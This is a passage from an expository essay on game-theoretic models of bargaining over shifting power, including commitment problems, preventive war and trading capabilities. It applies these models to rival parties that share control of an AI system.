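A party is dissatisfied only if its odds exceed its share by more than its own cost of breakdown per round. The two parties can never both be dissatisfied with the same division, because their odds add up to 1 and so do their shares. If a party dislikes risk, the utility it gets from its share replaces x in the formula, and it takes a larger gap between its odds and its share to make it dissatisfied.

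If a breakdown costs each party 0.5 and δ is 0.9, the two examples look like this:

| | b = 0.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 is dissatisfied when its share is | below 0.4 | between 0.55 and 0.95 |
| Party 2 is dissatisfied when party 1's share is | above 0.6 | between 0.05 and 0.45 |
| Neither is dissatisfied in the middle, from | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

When sensitivity is low, the party with the small share is discontented because it is stronger than its share suggests, but when sensitivity is high, the discontented party is the one that already has more than half. When b = 2, parties are also satisfied at the extremes, where one side has so little left that taking it isn't worth a breakdown.

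### The same ends under other bargaining rules

Fearon then allowed almost any bargaining rules. The parties could alternate offers or name their demands simultaneously, and the rules could change from one round to the next. He required only that the bargaining within each round end, and that either party be able to break off in any round instead of accepting a division.

His theorem concerns peaceful paths along which party 1's share either never falls or never rises. The key step is that such a path must move in favour of any party that is dissatisfied along it. Suppose party 1 is dissatisfied at 0.3 and expects its share to fall from there. It would get at most 0.3 in any later round, and its odds would only get worse. It already prefers a breakdown to having 0.3 forever, so it would break off at once, and the path would not be peaceful.

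A path cannot jump across a range where a party is dissatisfied, either. If b = 0.5 and party 1's share dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 and never recovered, accepting would be worth at most 3 to party 1, while fighting at its present odds would be worth 4.5, so it would fight. A path also cannot settle inside such a range, because the dissatisfied party would break off as the shares settled.

These steps determine where the paths can end. Fearon proved the theorem for smooth curves, but the straight-line examples illustrate it. With b = 0.5, every peaceful one-way path ends with party 1 holding between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the bargaining rules. With b = 2, a path that starts with party 1 holding between 0.55 and 0.95 ends with it holding at least 0.95, and a path that starts between 0.05 and 0.45 ends with it holding at most 0.05.

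When sensitivity is high and the starting share is between 0.45 and 0.55, the outcome depends on the bargaining rules. Both parties would rather keep such a division forever than fight, but that is not enough to make it last. When party 1 makes the offers, the share leaves the middle and cannot return.

More patience or a less damaging breakdown narrows the middle range in both cases, which makes the result fairer when sensitivity is low and more lopsided when it is high. At δ = 0.99 with the same c, the range runs from 0.49 to 0.51 for b = 0.5, so the parties end up very close to equality. For b = 2 it runs from 0.495 to 0.505, so from nearly every starting point, one party ends up losing almost everything.

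The theorem does not narrow down the outcome when neither party is dissatisfied at any division, as in the special case p(x) = x, where the outcome depends entirely on the bargaining rules. It also leaves open whether the parties avoid a breakdown, because it only describes the paths on which they do. Fearon's proof that they avoid one assumes that party 1 makes all the offers and that both parties have the same discount factor. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) argues that bargaining can fail if one party values the future more than the other. *The Slippery Slope of Concession* (Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine, 2009) shows that a series of small concessions can always prevent a fight if both sides have the same discount rate and know the same facts.

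The restriction to one-way paths excludes arrangements in which the share swings back and forth across the middle. Fearon thought such swings were implausible for territory, and wasteful if the parties dislike risk. He expected the theorem to hold without the restriction as long as the steps were small, but did not prove it. The exclusion matters more for an AI than for land, because two parties could easily take turns directing a shared system, while two states would be unlikely to hand a province back and forth every year.

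Both parties' odds also depend on there being only two of them. *The Emergence and Persistence of Oligarchy*, by Hwang and Jeon, studies larger groups that vote instead of fighting. A member's last share determines its voting weight and its chance of making the next proposal. If the members do not discount the future, one or two of them end up with the power. Fairly equal starting shares prevent rule by one. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025), competitors buy power, which improves their chances in later conflicts over resources. Equality can last in a small group, where close rivals keep pace with each other, but it always becomes unstable once the group is large enough. A low b does not protect the weaker members in either model, so Fearon's reassuring case may not carry over to an AI with many owners.

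### If both parties must consent to any change

In a footnote to the theorem, Fearon conjectures that if any change required both parties' consent, a division that leaves neither party dissatisfied would persist in every equilibrium without a breakdown. The party that would lose from a change could veto it, and the other party's threat to break off would not be credible, because it prefers the present division to a fight.

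If he is right, a veto would matter most when sensitivity is high. With b = 2 and an equal start, party 2 loses everything by round 35 when party 1 makes the offers, but with a veto it would keep its half. A veto would not protect party 2 at a start of 0.6, because party 1 is dissatisfied there and can credibly threaten to break off. With b = 0.5, a veto would change the final division less. A start of 0.2 would lead to 0.4 instead of 0.6, since party 1 loses its leverage to demand more once it is no longer dissatisfied. A start of 0.9 would still lead to 0.6.

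This conjecture seems to have no published proof or refutation, and as worded it probably needs another condition. Suppose that after a veto both parties decide at the same time whether to break off. If each expects the other to do so, neither can prevent the breakdown by holding back, so both may as well break off. Party 2 might then consent to a small loss rather than use its veto, even though both parties were content with the old division. Fearon's wording covers every peaceful equilibrium, including this one, though many game theorists would dismiss it because each party breaks off only on the assumption that the other will.

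Related models support the intuition but don't test it. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models two states that alternate offers while the old division stays in place, and either can attack instead. When their shares roughly match their odds of winning a war, neither is willing to use force, and when they know each other's preferences, bargaining never ends in war. But those odds are fixed and the first agreement ends the game, so a concession cannot weaken either state in a later round.

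Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, lets power change through the parties' own choices. A ruler divides a flow of benefits with an opposition that sometimes gets the chance to fight. At other times the ruler may get the chance to increase its odds of winning, up to a limit set by things like geography and military technology. Although the opposition has no veto, the ruler may stop well short of this limit when it is neither very high nor very low, because the opposition would fight if the ruler went further. Several stopping points can be self-enforcing in the same situation. Unless the limit is fairly low, the two sides can also fight even though a peaceful stopping point exists, because each suspects that the other will not respect it.

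## Shifts in leverage too large for any promise to cover

On Fearon's peaceful path, party 1 can always find a demand small enough for party 2 to accept. No such demand exists if party 1 is about to gain so much leverage that nothing it could credibly offer today would make up for what party 2 will lose. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows how large the gain has to be, and Powell's 2006 article applies the result to Fearon's game. Both are about states, factions and political parties, so the remarks on AI below extend them.

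### What party 1 can credibly offer

The parties divide benefits worth 1 in each round, so all present and future benefits together are worth B = 1/(1 − δ). A breakdown destroys a fraction d of this total, and whoever prevails takes the rest. If party 1 prevails with probability p, the parties can lock in the following amounts by breaking off now:

Party 1: M₁ = p(1 − d)B

Party 2: M₂ = (1 − p)(1 − d)B

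These add up to (1 − d)B. The remaining dB, which Powell calls the bargaining surplus, is what the parties save by not breaking off.

Suppose that party 1's odds will rise to p′ in the next round, which raises the amount it can lock in to M₁′. Party 2 will keep bargaining only if it can expect at least M₂. Party 1 can give up all of this round's benefits, which are worth 1. It can also promise party 2 a large part of the later benefits, but only up to a point. From the next round on, party 1 could get M₁′ by breaking off, so it would not keep a promise that left it with less. The most it can credibly promise from later rounds is therefore B − M₁′, worth δ(B − M₁′) today. Bargaining fails if party 2 can lock in more than both offers combined:

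M₂ > 1 + δ(B − M₁′)

This round's benefits plus the discounted value of all later ones make up the whole, so 1 + δB = B. The inequality then becomes M₂ + δM₁′ > B. Party 2 can secure M₂ today, party 1 can secure M₁′ tomorrow, and there is not enough to satisfy both. Subtracting M₁ from each side gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂)

The left side is the growth in party 1's leverage over one round, and the right side is the surplus from peace. If the growth is larger than the surplus, at least one party prefers a breakdown at some point on every peaceful path. The parties then can't reach a deal even if both know all the facts and see deals that would leave them better off. The condition never holds if leverage stays constant, because the left side is then negative while the surplus is not.

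### Why 0.7 is too much and 0.5 is not

Putting the odds into the condition and dividing by (1 − d)B gives

δp′ − p > d/(1 − d)

For very patient parties, δ is close to 1 and the left side reduces to the rise in party 1's odds. If a breakdown destroys 20% of the value, the critical rise is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

Suppose δ is 0.99, so that all benefits together are worth 100, and party 1's odds are now 0.3. Party 1 can lock in 0.3 × 80 = 24 by breaking off, and party 2 can lock in 0.7 × 80 = 56, which leaves a surplus of 20.

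If party 1's odds are about to rise to 0.7, it will be able to lock in 56 from the next round on. At most, party 1 can credibly offer party 2 everything in this round and 44 from the later rounds, which is worth 1 + 0.99 × 44 ≈ 44.6. Party 2 breaks off instead because that gets it 56.

If the odds will rise only to 0.5, party 1 will be able to lock in 40, and it can offer 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. That is more than 56, so a peaceful deal exists. With these numbers, the offer is too small if party 1's odds will rise above about 0.556.

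The critical rise depends heavily on how much a breakdown would destroy.

| Share of the value that a breakdown destroys | Critical rise in party 1's odds, for very patient parties |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

If a breakdown would destroy at least half of the value, no shift can meet the condition. A destructive breakdown therefore makes it easier for the parties to stay at peace, although in Fearon's game it also lets party 1 take larger slices.

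The condition guarantees a breakdown when it holds, but bargaining can also break down when it doesn't. The condition is based on the best terms for party 2 that party 1 could ever credibly accept, and party 2 can count on those terms only if it makes the offers. In the milder case, party 2 would then give party 1 a share of 0.4 from the second round on and keep 0.6. If party 1 made the offers instead, it would leave party 2 only 0.4, which is what a breakdown would then be worth to party 2. Party 2 would expect 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6 from going along, so it would break off even though the odds rise only to 0.5. The preventive-war game described earlier also breaks down after quite small shifts because the rising party makes the demands.

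### Coups, civil wars and first strikes

Powell found the same problem in models of very different conflicts. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of political transitions, a recession while the poor are in power reduces what the rich would lose by staging a coup. The poor can cut taxes on the rich to zero this year, but that isn't enough to prevent a coup. The economy will probably recover next year, the threat of a coup will disappear, and the poor will then want to raise taxes again. The rich know this, so they seize power while they can. In Fearon's model of long civil wars, rebels fight a temporarily weak government because they expect it to recover and take back any autonomy it has granted. In Rui de Figueiredo's model, which involves no violence, a political party that rarely wins office ties its policies up in burdensome procedures when it does win, because its opponents would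 otherwise repeal them after the next election.

Powell showed in 2006 that first-strike advantages also meet this condition. A party that bargains instead of attacking lets the other strike first if it chooses, which immediately lowers the bargaining party's chance of winning. If a breakdown destroys 20% of the value, and striking first rather than being struck raises a party's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, at least one party will prefer to strike under any division.

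The mathematical case that such shifts cause breakdowns is stronger than the evidence that they do so in practice. The best statistical support Powell could cite comes from American state politics. De Figueiredo found that legislators tend to strengthen the governor's veto over spending when they expect to lose control of the legislature, and he and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose rules on state agencies when their hold on power looked temporary. But a change of a few seats can shift power that far only because strong institutions give a bare majority large privileges. Where institutions are weak, it is less clear what could shift power so quickly, though a third party changing sides is one possibility. In a random sample of 30 of the 139 civil wars that began after 1945, Fearon and David Laitin found that wars tended to end when foreign support for one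 side changed.

Powell suspected that most rivalries do not meet this condition. He thought that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to explain wars in this way, and that a party that sees itself falling behind can often spend more on arms to catch up.

### A slow shift can add up

Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. The one-round condition misses these cases because it only accounts for the shift over a single round.

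Suppose, for example, that party 1's odds rise from 0.3 to 0.7 over 20 rounds, or two points a round. Even if party 2 received everything during those rounds, party 1 could then lock in 56, which is worth 0.99²⁰ × 56 = 45.8 at the start. That leaves at most 54.2 for party 2, which could get 56 by breaking off immediately. Each round's rise is far below 25 points, but the whole rise comes too soon for 20 rounds of concessions to make up for it. If the same rise took 30 rounds, up to 58.6 would remain for party 2, so waiting could be better than breaking off.

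Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. If party 1's odds were to stay at 0.3 for fifty rounds and then rise to 0.7, party 2 would have no reason to give up the good rounds by breaking off at the start. It could wait until just before the rise. Years of smooth cooperation over a shared AI would therefore be weak evidence of safety if everyone knew that party 1's new chip plants were due to open at the end of them.

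In Fearon's game, party 1's leverage can rise slowly from even odds to certainty without a breakdown. Party 1 grows stronger there only by gaining a larger share, and it chooses demands small enough for party 2 to accept. This doesn't contradict the example above, because in that example party 1 grows stronger on a fixed schedule, whatever the parties agree.

These demands also shrink as the parties become more patient. With p(x) = x, δ = 0.9 and a breakdown cost of 0.5, party 1's odds rise from 0.5 to 0.55 over ten rounds. A benefit ten rounds away is worth 35% as much as the same benefit now, so party 2 loses little by waiting. At δ = 0.99 the parties value the distant future much more, but the same rise takes 1,000 rounds. A fixed schedule does not slow down this way, so patience makes it more dangerous.

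### Borrowing against future leverage

Party 1's problem in the first example is partly a shortage of ready money. It will be strong and well off from the next round on, but it can only hand over one round's benefits now. Powell notes in passing that access to capital markets or outside aid would help. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, added a bond market to the preventive-war model to find out how much. (A revised version with a fourth author appeared in 2022 as *Preventive war and sovereign debt*.)

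Party 1 fell short by 56 − 44.6 = 11.4 when its odds were about to rise to 0.7. If an outside lender advances party 1 this amount and party 1 passes it on to party 2, party 2 has as much as a breakdown would give it. After repaying the loan, party 1 has about 44 in present value, compared with 24 from a breakdown. If the rise were certain and the interest rate no higher than the parties' discount rate, a loan could close any gap of this kind.

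In the model, the rise happens only with some probability, and lenders charge more than the parties' own discount rate. Borrowing therefore raises the size of shift needed to cause a war, but large enough shifts still cause one. In those cases, either lenders won't lend enough because they doubt party 1 could repay, or the loan is so expensive that party 1 would rather fight.

Unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous. If party 1 has a one-in-four chance of a 40-point rise, party 2 expects to lose the same amount on average as it would from a guaranteed 10-point rise, and needs the same compensation. But if party 1 would need the 40-point rise to repay the loan, the lenders lose their money three times out of four and will demand a very high rate or refuse. Krainin and colleagues suggest that this could make nuclear weapons programmes harder to settle peacefully than purchases of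 conventional arms. A party sharing an AI would be in a similar position if it hoped for a research breakthrough of its own. Higher interest rates in the wider economy also raise the risk of war, because they make these loans more expensive.

The loan has to come from outside the rivalry. A loan from party 2 would add nothing to what the parties could already divide, and party 1 could default on it as easily as it could break any other promise. Loans from other states that the war might eventually reach do not remove the danger either. The model also optimistically assumes that party 1 repays whenever it can.

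### When the smallest concession moves leverage by a jump

The shifts in leverage discussed so far in this section had outside causes. When a concession causes the shift, party 1 can normally keep the shift small by asking for less. Fearon identified two situations in which party 1 can't reduce its demand enough to do this.

One source of such shifts is a jump in the leverage function, where a small gain in share brings a large gain in bargaining power. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river or mountain range. Taking a few more fields on its own side makes little difference to a state's odds of winning a war, but a foothold on the far side may make a large one. Border fortifications and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights can have the same effect. With a shared AI, the equivalent might be the point at which a party could retrain the system alone.

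A jump does no harm if both parties are satisfied with the division just before it, because they can stay there. Suppose party 1 has a share of 0.4, its odds are 0.5, δ is 0.9 and a breakdown reduces each party's payoff by 0.5. Party 1 expects 4.5 from a breakdown and only 4 from keeping its share forever, so party 2 has to concede something. But any share above 0.4 raises party 1's odds to 0.52.

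Party 2 also expects 4.5 from breaking off now. If it makes the smallest possible concession, it gets almost 0.6 this round. A breakdown next round would then give it 0.48 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.3, or 3.87 after discounting. The total is almost 4.47, which is less than 4.5, so party 2 breaks off. Each party would get 5 from an equal division that lasted. Party 1 would promise not to exploit the extra two percentage points if the promise could bind it.

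In this example, any jump of more than about 1.7 points leads to a breakdown. At δ = 0.99, with the same cost, a jump of about a tenth of a point is enough. As before, a more patient party 2 cares more about a lasting loss of leverage and less about delaying a breakdown. Party 1 can respond by cutting thinner slices, but it can't shrink a jump.

A jump can also stay harmless for a long time, then become dangerous because of a small change elsewhere. In Fearon's extreme version of the river example, each state holds half the territory, and whichever crosses the river is certain to win. Neither state is dissatisfied while each has an even chance of winning at the river. But if one state gets better at turning its resources into military power and its chance rises to 0.6, it may want more than half. Its rival can't give it even a little more without losing everything, so they fight.

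### When the object comes in lumps

Leverage can also change smoothly when the object can be divided only into pieces of a certain size. Fearon mentions nationalist attachments that make holding only part of a region worthless to a government, and parties bargaining over a limited number of possible electoral systems. An AI could give a party any weight, but seats on a board that oversees the AI come in whole numbers.

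Suppose party 1 holds 0.2 and the parties can only move the division in steps of 0.02. With low sensitivity (b = 0.5), party 1's odds are 0.35, so it is dissatisfied. Each step raises its odds by 0.01. If δ is 0.9 and a breakdown costs each party 0.5, party 2 expects 6 from breaking off and at least 0.78 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 6.09 from conceding one step, so it concedes. If δ is 0.99, breaking off is worth 64.5 and conceding the same step is worth 0.78 + 0.99 × 63.5 = 63.6, so party 2 prefers to break off.

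Making the pieces smaller helps only if patience is held fixed. Fearon found that however small the pieces are, a patient enough party 2 will fight rather than give one up to a dissatisfied party 1. Once neither party is dissatisfied, the division stops changing.

He therefore concluded that moderate imbalances are the dangerous ones when the object comes in lumps. Neither party is dissatisfied when the shares are roughly equal or when one party has almost everything. In between, one party is dissatisfied and the other won't concede enough to satisfy it. The demands that lead to war come from the larger party when sensitivity is high and from the smaller one when it is low.

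Diplomats had long held that imbalances of power cause wars, while scholars such as Georg Simmel and Geoffrey Blainey argued that a rough balance was more dangerous because both sides might think they could win. One objection to the diplomats' view is that a weaker state could concede enough to avoid a war, but Fearon argues that it may refuse if even a small concession would noticeably weaken it.

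"Moderate" covers a wide range here, though. With b = 2 and a fixed breakdown cost of 0.5, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 widens the range in which party 1 is dissatisfied from 0.55–0.95 to 0.505–0.995. So greater patience, which makes lumps dangerous, also makes almost every unequal division dangerous. If a breakdown instead destroyed 20% of everything, party 1 would be dissatisfied only between about 0.67 and 0.8, however patient it was.

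### How large does a jump have to be?

If any jump can lead patient rivals to fight, as Fearon found, his peaceful path would rarely hold in practice, because rivers and ridges must make small jumps common. Powell replied that the result is "not robust". In Fearon's model, a breakdown destroys a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to the total value of the future as the parties become more patient. If each side loses 0.5, a breakdown wastes 10% of the total at δ = 0.9 and 1% at δ = 0.99. Powell thought it more natural for a breakdown to destroy a fixed fraction d of the total, however patient the parties are. He concluded that a jump must then be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure a fight.

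Fearon had partly anticipated this objection, writing in a footnote that his result on lumps does not depend on the cost of war becoming negligible as patience grows. Powell's appendix shows that changing how breakdown costs work isn't enough to produce the threshold. The threshold also depends on whether the dissatisfied party or the conceding party makes the offers.

In one example, both parties are very patient and a breakdown destroys 20% of the total value. Party 1 holds a share of 0.4 and would prevail in a breakdown with probability 0.6. A breakdown is therefore worth 0.48 per round to party 1 and 0.32 to party 2. Party 1 is dissatisfied because 0.48 is more than its current share. Any concession would raise party 1's probability of prevailing to 0.7.

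If party 1 makes the offers, it will use its new leverage to push party 2 down to party 2's breakdown value, which will then be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per round. Party 2 does better by fighting now for 0.32. A smaller jump would also leave party 2 with less than 0.32, so any jump leads to a fight if the parties are patient enough.

If party 2 makes the offers, it has to give party 1 only what a breakdown would be worth to party 1 after the jump, which is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Party 2 keeps 0.44 and has no reason to fight. It would fight only if the jump raised party 1's odds by more than 25 points, to above 0.85. The party that makes the offers gets the surplus from peace, which here helps offset party 2's loss of leverage.

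With Fearon's fixed costs, patience makes the surplus so small that it protects party 2 hardly at all, even if party 2 receives all of it. The threshold therefore appears only if both assumptions change:

| Jump that leads very patient parties to fight | The dissatisfied party makes the offers | The conceding party makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown costs a fixed amount | Any jump | Any jump |
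| A breakdown destroys a fraction d of everything | Any jump | More than d/(1 − d) |

Fearon considered the case in which party 1 is dissatisfied and makes the offers, and his conclusion holds there under either kind of cost. Powell is right that small jumps need not be fatal in general, but his main text attributes the difference to costs alone, which is only half of the explanation.

All four entries assume nearly perfect patience. Fearon warned in another footnote that the usual argument for studying this limit doesn't apply to his game. In ordinary bargaining models, a round is the time it takes to answer an offer, which can be very short. His rounds must also be long enough for a party to turn its gains into strength. For a shared AI that the developers retrain once a year, δ might be 0.9 or 0.95, and very small jumps would often be safe. In the earlier example with fixed costs and δ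 = 0.9, party 2 would still have conceded if the jump had been only one point.

The table also suggests a safeguard for a shared AI. When a concession would cause an unavoidable jump in leverage, peace would be more likely to last if the party making the concession also had the right to propose the terms that follow, and if a breakdown would do lasting damage to what both parties could get from AI. Nobody has tested this in a model of AI, and the right to propose would help only if the other party could not use its new leverage to take it away.

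### An object that nobody can divide

In the extreme case, the object cannot be divided. In 1995, Fearon treated indivisibility as a separate explanation for war, and later scholars gave it more weight than he did, particularly in disputes over holy places and ethnic homelands. Powell argued that it is just another commitment problem.

In the earlier single round of bargaining, party 1 would prevail with probability 0.6, and fighting was worth 0.48 to party 1 and 0.32 to party 2. If the object can't be divided, the parties can draw lots with the same odds. This is worth 0.6 to party 1 and 0.4 to party 2, so both do better than by fighting. The same argument works for any wasteful way of settling a dispute, however complicated, because the parties can copy its odds in a lottery and avoid the waste. It works even for parties who enjoy taking risks, since the lottery is exactly as risky as the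 fight.

If party 2 loses the lottery, it gets nothing by accepting the result and 0.32 by fighting, so it fights. Party 1 can foresee this and has little reason to take part. Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

If two parties drew lots for the only master key to a shared AI, the loser would still have its chips or power station, so it could still break up the project. It would accept the result only if the draw also took away that ability, or if it kept enough of the benefits to prefer continuing.

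## Trading the sources of power as well as the benefits

Powell's condition describes a party whose leverage is about to grow by more than it can compensate the other party for today. Chadefaux asked why that party would let its leverage grow so much. If party 1's future strength would drive party 2 to break off, and a breakdown would leave both worse off, party 1 has a reason to give up some of that strength in advance. States do this when they withdraw troops from a border, create a demilitarised zone or abandon a weapons programme. Fearon mentioned this possibility in 1995 but did not work it out.

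### Benefits and capabilities

In his dissertation, *Negotiating Power*, Chadefaux (2009) models parties that bargain over both benefits and capabilities. Parties value benefits for their own sake, while capabilities matter only because they improve a party's odds in a fight. A party can turn resources such as money into either one, much as a government chooses between guns and butter. Capabilities include the positions of troops as well as weapons. Troops at a border are a different capability from the same troops far behind it, so moving them back is a concession.

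He wrote about states. For a shared AI, the benefits would be weight in the system's objectives or a share of its computing time, and the capabilities would include chips, control of the electricity supply and copies of the model.

The game has two rounds. In each, party 1 proposes to take a share x of that round's benefits and a share r of the capabilities, which sets its odds p(r) in the next round. Party 2 accepts the package or breaks off. A breakdown works as in Fearon's game, and each party loses a fixed amount c.

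Suppose for now that party 1 can offer only benefits, as in the preventive-war game. Let δ be 0.9 and c be 0.1, and let party 1's odds be about to rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The benefits of both rounds together are worth 1.9, so breaking off now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23 to party 2. If party 2 waits, it can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 in the second round, which is worth 0.09 today. Even if party 1 gives it everything in the first round, party 2 gets only 1.09, so it breaks off. In general, Chadefaux's Proposition 1 has the parties fight if

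p₂ > [(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c]/δ

where p₁ and p₂ are party 1's odds in the two rounds, and δ and c belong to party 2. Here the limit is about 0.64.

Suppose party 1 now hands over enough capabilities to keep its odds at 0.3, and asks for 0.3 of the first round's benefits. Party 2 gets 0.7 now and will get 0.6 in the second round, for a total of 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.24. This is more than 1.23, so it accepts. Party 1 gets 0.3 now and 0.4 in the second round, because party 2 will give up an extra 0.1 to avoid the cost of a fight. Party 1's total is 0.66, compared with 0.47 from a breakdown.

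### Why the size of the shift stops mattering

Chadefaux proves (Proposition 2) that every subgame perfect equilibrium is peaceful when the parties can bargain over both objects. His proof relies on the package just described, which leaves capabilities unchanged and gives party 1 a share equal to its present odds. Party 2 always accepts this package because doing so preserves its present odds and postpones the losses from a fight. Party 1 always does better with the package than by fighting, so it never has a reason to make an offer that party 2 would refuse. The result holds however fast leverage would otherwise shift, and even if one party is more patient than the other, as long as neither is risk-seeking.

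Party 1 doesn't have to give up all of its growth. In the example, it could let its odds rise to 0.64 and, in exchange, leave party 2 all of the first round's benefits. Or it could keep its odds at 0.3 and take 0.31 of the first round's benefits. Both packages are worth 0.67 to party 1.

The offer is credible because party 1 delivers it immediately and makes no promise to be generous in the second round. Party 1 will still take as much as its leverage allows in that round, but it will have less leverage.

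The result depends heavily on the assumption that the parties can set r at any level. It also helps that the game ends after two rounds, so party 1 has no time to rebuild. Chadefaux considers the objection that a state with a fast-growing economy can scrap its ships today and still be much stronger in twenty years. To keep party 2 satisfied over many rounds, such a state would have to keep handing over strength or slow its own growth. He doubts, for example, that China would accept slower growth just to reassure its neighbours.

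### When one object is both a benefit and a capability

Growth is hard to trade away because it pays for both consumption and weapons. Chadefaux drops r to study the hardest case, in which every benefit is also a capability. The result is Fearon's game cut to two rounds, except that the parties can have different discount factors.

That change is enough to bring breakdown back. According to Proposition 3, no peaceful equilibrium exists if no first-round share x gives both parties at least what they expect from fighting. For parties that do not mind risk, the two requirements are:

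Party 1: x + δ₁[p(x) + c₂] ≥ (1 + δ₁)p(x₀) − c₁

Party 2: (1 − x) + δ₂[1 − p(x) − c₂] ≥ (1 + δ₂)[1 − p(x₀)] − c₂

In each line, the left side is the payoff from accepting x and then settling in the second round, and the right side is the payoff from fighting now.

Suppose party 1 starts with a share of 0.6 and each party loses 0.02 if bargaining breaks down. With a sensitivity of b = 2, party 1's odds are 0.7. The table shows what each party would accept.

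| b | δ₁ | δ₂ | Party 1 needs at least | Party 2 allows at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.622 | 0.636 | Deal |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.665 | 0.636 | Breakdown |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.698 | Deal |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.580 | 0.601 | Deal |

A patient party 1 can accept 0.622 now because the extra leverage will bring it about 0.76 in the next round. An impatient party 1 hardly counts the next round, so it wants nearly the full 0.7 that fighting would give it on average. But each extra point of share lowers party 2's odds in the next round by two points, and party 2 cares a great deal about that round. At 0.665, party 2 would get 0.47 in total, compared with 0.55 from fighting. Bargaining therefore risks breaking down when the rising party is impatient and the declining party is patient. In the opposite case, the parties have more room for a deal than when both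 are patient.

In this example, the parties must differ greatly in patience for no deal to exist. A deal exists if δ₁, the weight party 1 gives the next round relative to the present one, is at least about 0.47. Even with δ₁ at 0.1, a deal exists if each party loses at least 0.05 in a breakdown.

The problem arises because each party's share of the benefits also changes its future bargaining power. If this impatient party 1 could take 0.7 of the benefits while its odds of winning a fight stayed at 0.7, it would get 0.77 in total, compared with 0.75 from fighting, and party 2 would also do slightly better. This is a reason for parties sharing an AI to separate, if they can, the aims the system serves from the tools that would decide who wins if their agreement broke down.

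A flat leverage function can also meet Chadefaux's condition, although he connects the danger with a steep one. Let b be 0.5 and party 1 start with 0.9 of the benefits, which again gives it odds of 0.7. Party 1 is now the declining party, because its share is too large for its odds. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.1, party 1 needs at least 0.736 and party 2 allows at most 0.727, so they fight. Among these straight-line functions, only b = 1 guarantees a deal from any starting share, however much the parties differ in patience.

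Nobody can observe a state's discount factor, so the result is hard to test. Chadefaux suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair, though he calls this kind of mapping "perilous".

Unequal patience can also cause bargaining to break down even when leverage never changes. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) studies fights that take several rounds to resolve, during which each side keeps part of what they are fighting over. The Tamil Tigers, for example, lost Sri Lanka's civil war but governed their own territory for more than two decades. Suppose a fight lasts three rounds and reduces each party's payoff by 0.1 per round, and that party 2 would hold 80% of the benefits meanwhile but has only a 10% chance of winning. With a δ of 0.6, party 2 would settle only for a permanent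 share of at least 0.57, while party 1, with a δ of 0.95, wants at least 0.79, so no split satisfies both. A company that physically held the data centre of a shared AI might likewise welcome a long legal or political fight that it expected to lose.

### Strength that a party cannot or will not give up

A party can transfer warships, but not morale, training or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such qualities mostly multiply the effect of material strength and do little without it. If power has the form MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material strength and I is everything intangible, a party can always offset a gain in I by reducing M.

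But the reduction may be enormous. If a is 0.5 and I doubles, halving M keeps power constant. If a is 0.2, the party has to give up fifteen sixteenths of M. Engineers who have learned how to build an advanced AI can't unlearn it, so a party that wanted to reassure its partner might have to give up nearly all of its chips. Some capabilities are also indivisible. Chadefaux gives the example of a first nuclear weapon, where a rising state may have to choose between a concession too small to prevent a war and one so large that it leaves the state at the other side's mercy.

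A third party raises a different difficulty, because a party that gives up strength to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against another. In Chadefaux's Proposition 4, party 1 shares one territory with party 2 and another with party 3. Parties 2 and 3 have no dealings with each other, nobody can form an alliance, and all three are equally patient. Party 1 is growing stronger relative to party 2 and can keep the peace only by giving up land, which weakens it against party 3.

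Suppose party 1 would beat party 2 today with probability 0.6, and that this would rise to 0.9 after a peaceful settlement. If δ is 0.9 and fighting costs each side 0.05, party 2 will settle only if party 1 takes no more than about a third of the land between them. Party 3 would then beat party 1 with probability 0.7. If party 1 fights party 2 instead, party 3's probability of beating party 1 will be 0.3 if party 1 wins all the land and 0.9 if it loses it all, or 0.54 on average. Party 1 fights if this reduction from 0.7 to 0.54 is larger than the two sides' combined cost of fighting divided by δ. The reduction is 0.16 and the threshold is 0.11, so parties 1 and 2 go to war even though all the parties know the facts.

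More neighbours make this worse, since a concession to one weakens party 1 against all the rest. Alliances might change the result, but Chadefaux left them for later work. Because land is again both a benefit and a capability, the model does not show that a third party would upset a trade in pure capabilities. The worry still seems realistic for AI, since a developer that gave up chips to reassure its partner would also fall behind competitors outside the project.

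Leaders can have their own reasons to refuse a trade. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed the London Naval Treaty. Many right-wing politicians and the army saw this as a betrayal, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. A leader who makes the trade may also lose office to someone who values weapons for their own sake and starts rebuilding. The rival has to consider this when deciding how much today's concession is worth.

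### Limiting battleships in 1922

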